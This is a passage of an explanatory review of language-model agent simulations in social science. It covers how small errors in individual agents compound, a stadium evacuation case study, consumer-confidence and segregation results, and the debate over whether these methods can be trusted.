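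A level 1 model can show that a pattern is possible. It can also be useful for forecasting if researchers can check the forecasts against what happens. But to predict what a new policy would change, they have to claim that some part of the simulation represents a real cause, and at level 1 they have no basis for that claim.

The scale is better for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding whether to trust a model. Any relevant evidence is enough for level 3, whether one weak comparison or ten strong ones, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this level needs refining. Troitzsch's school model would arguably reach level 3, since it had a hypothesis about hiring and matched real data, even though it had the cause wrong.

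### Why accurate agents can form an inaccurate population

Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often use evidence about individual agents to support claims about the whole simulation. For example, they may show that an agent remembers facts and acts in character, then treat polarisation in the simulation as credible. In a rule-based model, evidence that an agent works would show only that the program had no bug.

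Small errors in individual behaviour can grow when agents interact. Suppose everyone who shares a false story shows it to ten new people, each of whom shares it with probability 0.09. One share leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on. The expected total, including the first share, is

1 / (1 − 10 × 0.09) = 10

If simulated users share the story with probability 0.095, the total is 20. Researchers would need to observe about 13,000 decisions before a difference of half a percentage point reached two standard errors. These agents would pass almost any practical test of individual behaviour, yet the simulation would overestimate the story's spread by a factor of two. At a probability of 0.1 or more, the formula no longer gives a finite total, and the story can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

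Interaction also changes what the agents respond to. An agent that reacts realistically to people's posts may react differently to the longer, politer posts of other agents. Other agents then respond to its replies, creating conversations that nobody tested. In one study in Larooij and Törnberg's review, agents reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where early votes influence later ones, but the effect was stronger than among people. Too little variety among personas can make the problem worse.

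### Wrong settings or a missing behaviour

*Model Capacity Frontier* proposes a method for deciding whether to adjust a model's settings or redesign the model when its simulated population doesn't match the data. The modeller runs the same design with many plausible settings and measures several kinds of error. The design's "frontier" consists of the settings that no others beat on every measure, and it shows the best fit the design can achieve. Three signs point to a fault in the design: the best settings lie at the edge of the plausible range, the error hardly changes whatever the settings, or the agents have no way to perform the behaviour needed.

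The researchers tested this on about 12,300 people leaving a stadium after a university graduation ceremony, using video from 2025 and 2026. They compared the number of people in one area over time, where people were, and which way they walked. A direction error of 0 means the right way, 1 means at a right angle, and 2 means the opposite way.

In the conventional model, people wait in their seats and then walk to the nearest exit. Across 512 settings, the error in direction was never below 1.15. Changing the settings couldn't help much, because they controlled timing and movement but not destinations. The area also emptied too quickly, even when people stayed seated for as long as the video allowed.

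In the second design, the language model GPT-6 Luna chose where people went and let families coordinate. The third design also allowed families to gather somewhere and linger. The table shows the median change in error across 16 settings that all three designs shared. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Change | Number of people | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses destinations | +81 | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
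| Gathering added | −276 | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
| Conventional model to final design | −223 | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

The first change seemed to make the model worse on two of the three measures, but it showed that the conventional model had matched the timing partly by accident, because everyone got stuck at the nearest exits. Once people spread out over more exits, the area emptied even faster, and the researchers could see that the model left out lingering. Similarly, if a fraud simulation produces too few repeat victims under every plausible setting, the reason might be that the offenders have no way to share the names of people who have paid.

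The final design is still far from accurate. Even the second design's best direction error, 0.82, is equivalent to walking about 80 degrees off course everywhere. The researchers ran the language-model designs with only 16 settings and one run each. They took the gathering places partly from the same ceremonies they used to score the model, and they plan to test it on the 2027 ceremony. They didn't try a rule-based model with the same new behaviours, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required a language model.

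### The favourable case

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that such problems are tractable. They name five: too little diversity, bias, eagerness to please the user, human-like answers produced by processes unlike human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They recommend giving models more context and fine-tuning them on social science data. In their view, simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, and better models may soon allow wider use.

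*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that bases its simulated people and environments on real data. Its strongest result is an estimate of monthly consumer confidence. Simulated households, modelled on American survey data, read the economic news available at the time and answered the official survey questions. From January 2020 to March 2026, their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the American index and a smaller average error than 12 statistical methods.

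The platform also blends each estimate with the previous month's official figure, which helps because confidence usually changes slowly. In a separate test, removing this step raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points. Removing the personas raised it to 3.48, so the simulated households did contribute. For the three months after the language model's stated knowledge cutoff, the error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best statistical method, which is encouraging but comes from a very short test.

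Over 32 months, a similar simulation of 300 manufacturing firms was right 58.6 per cent of the time about whether an index of business activity would rise or fall. Coin flips would do at least that well more than a fifth of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also report a simulation of opinions on Twitter during three American social movements, in which language-model agents played the 300 most influential and active users and simple rules governed 700 others. For all five rules and all three movements, this mixture followed the trend in opinion more closely than the rules alone. The agents took the same side as the real users 90 to 97 per cent of the time, but their F1 score was only 0.34 to 0.37. If that score gives equal weight to support, neutrality and opposition, a program that assigned everyone the majority view and was right 95 per cent of the time would score about 0.32. The agents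 may therefore have identified few of the people who disagreed with the majority.

Another test simulated residential segregation in Chicago. It started from the 2010 census pattern with 15 per cent of households moved at random, which lowered an index of segregation between Black and white residents from 0.835 to 0.716. After 15 steps the index had risen back to 0.782. When the prompt left out race, segregation fell further. But the designers also limited how many households could move and where, and without these limits segregation rose above the census level. The limits therefore largely determined how far the agents' choices raised segregation.

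*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of error. The system turns a written request into a simulation, drawing people from surveys and censuses, places from maps, and relationships from real networks. The language model has to build the program from 26 standard operations, such as sending a message or transferring money, rather than write all the code freely. On 193 tasks, the system scored 168.6 out of 200, compared with about 149 for each of two other systems. The gap between the best and worst language models for writing the programs shrank from 67 to 26 points.

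These scores are closer to verification than to validation, because they mainly measure whether a program runs and follows the request. Another language model awards half the points. He and colleagues also report three real cases in which using real data for the people, places and networks brought the simulation closer to observed outcomes. This supports using real data, though the remaining error can still be large.

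### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement is about what simulations are for. Larooij and Törnberg think simulations may be most useful for developing early ideas, which is close to what Anthis and colleagues recommend. Zhao and colleagues describe a university emergency team that spent a year helping to design simulations. The team doubted the simulations' predictions but found them useful for brainstorming, because mistakes in a simulation reminded members of practical concerns such as wheelchair ramps. The consumer confidence estimates don't conflict with these views, since anyone can check them against the official index every month.

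The two sides disagree about whether the weaknesses are temporary. Anthis and colleagues expect better models and evaluation to overcome them. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the complexity that makes the agents lifelike also makes them hard to calibrate and understand, so the simulations are neither as clear as Schelling's model nor supported by real data. The stadium study partly supports both views, because the researchers found a missing behaviour and corrected much of the error, but needed video of the real event to do it.

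They also differ over what a good overall match proves. Zhang and colleagues use their simulated households to identify who reacts to which news, reporting findings such as that the poorest quarter reacts most to broad economic and price shocks, and that Republican-leaning households react most to news about trade and geopolitics. By Zhao and colleagues' standard, matching the national index doesn't support these conclusions, because different combinations of group reactions could produce the same total. The University of Michigan, which runs the American survey, also publishes results by income and party, so researchers could compare the simulated groups with real ones.
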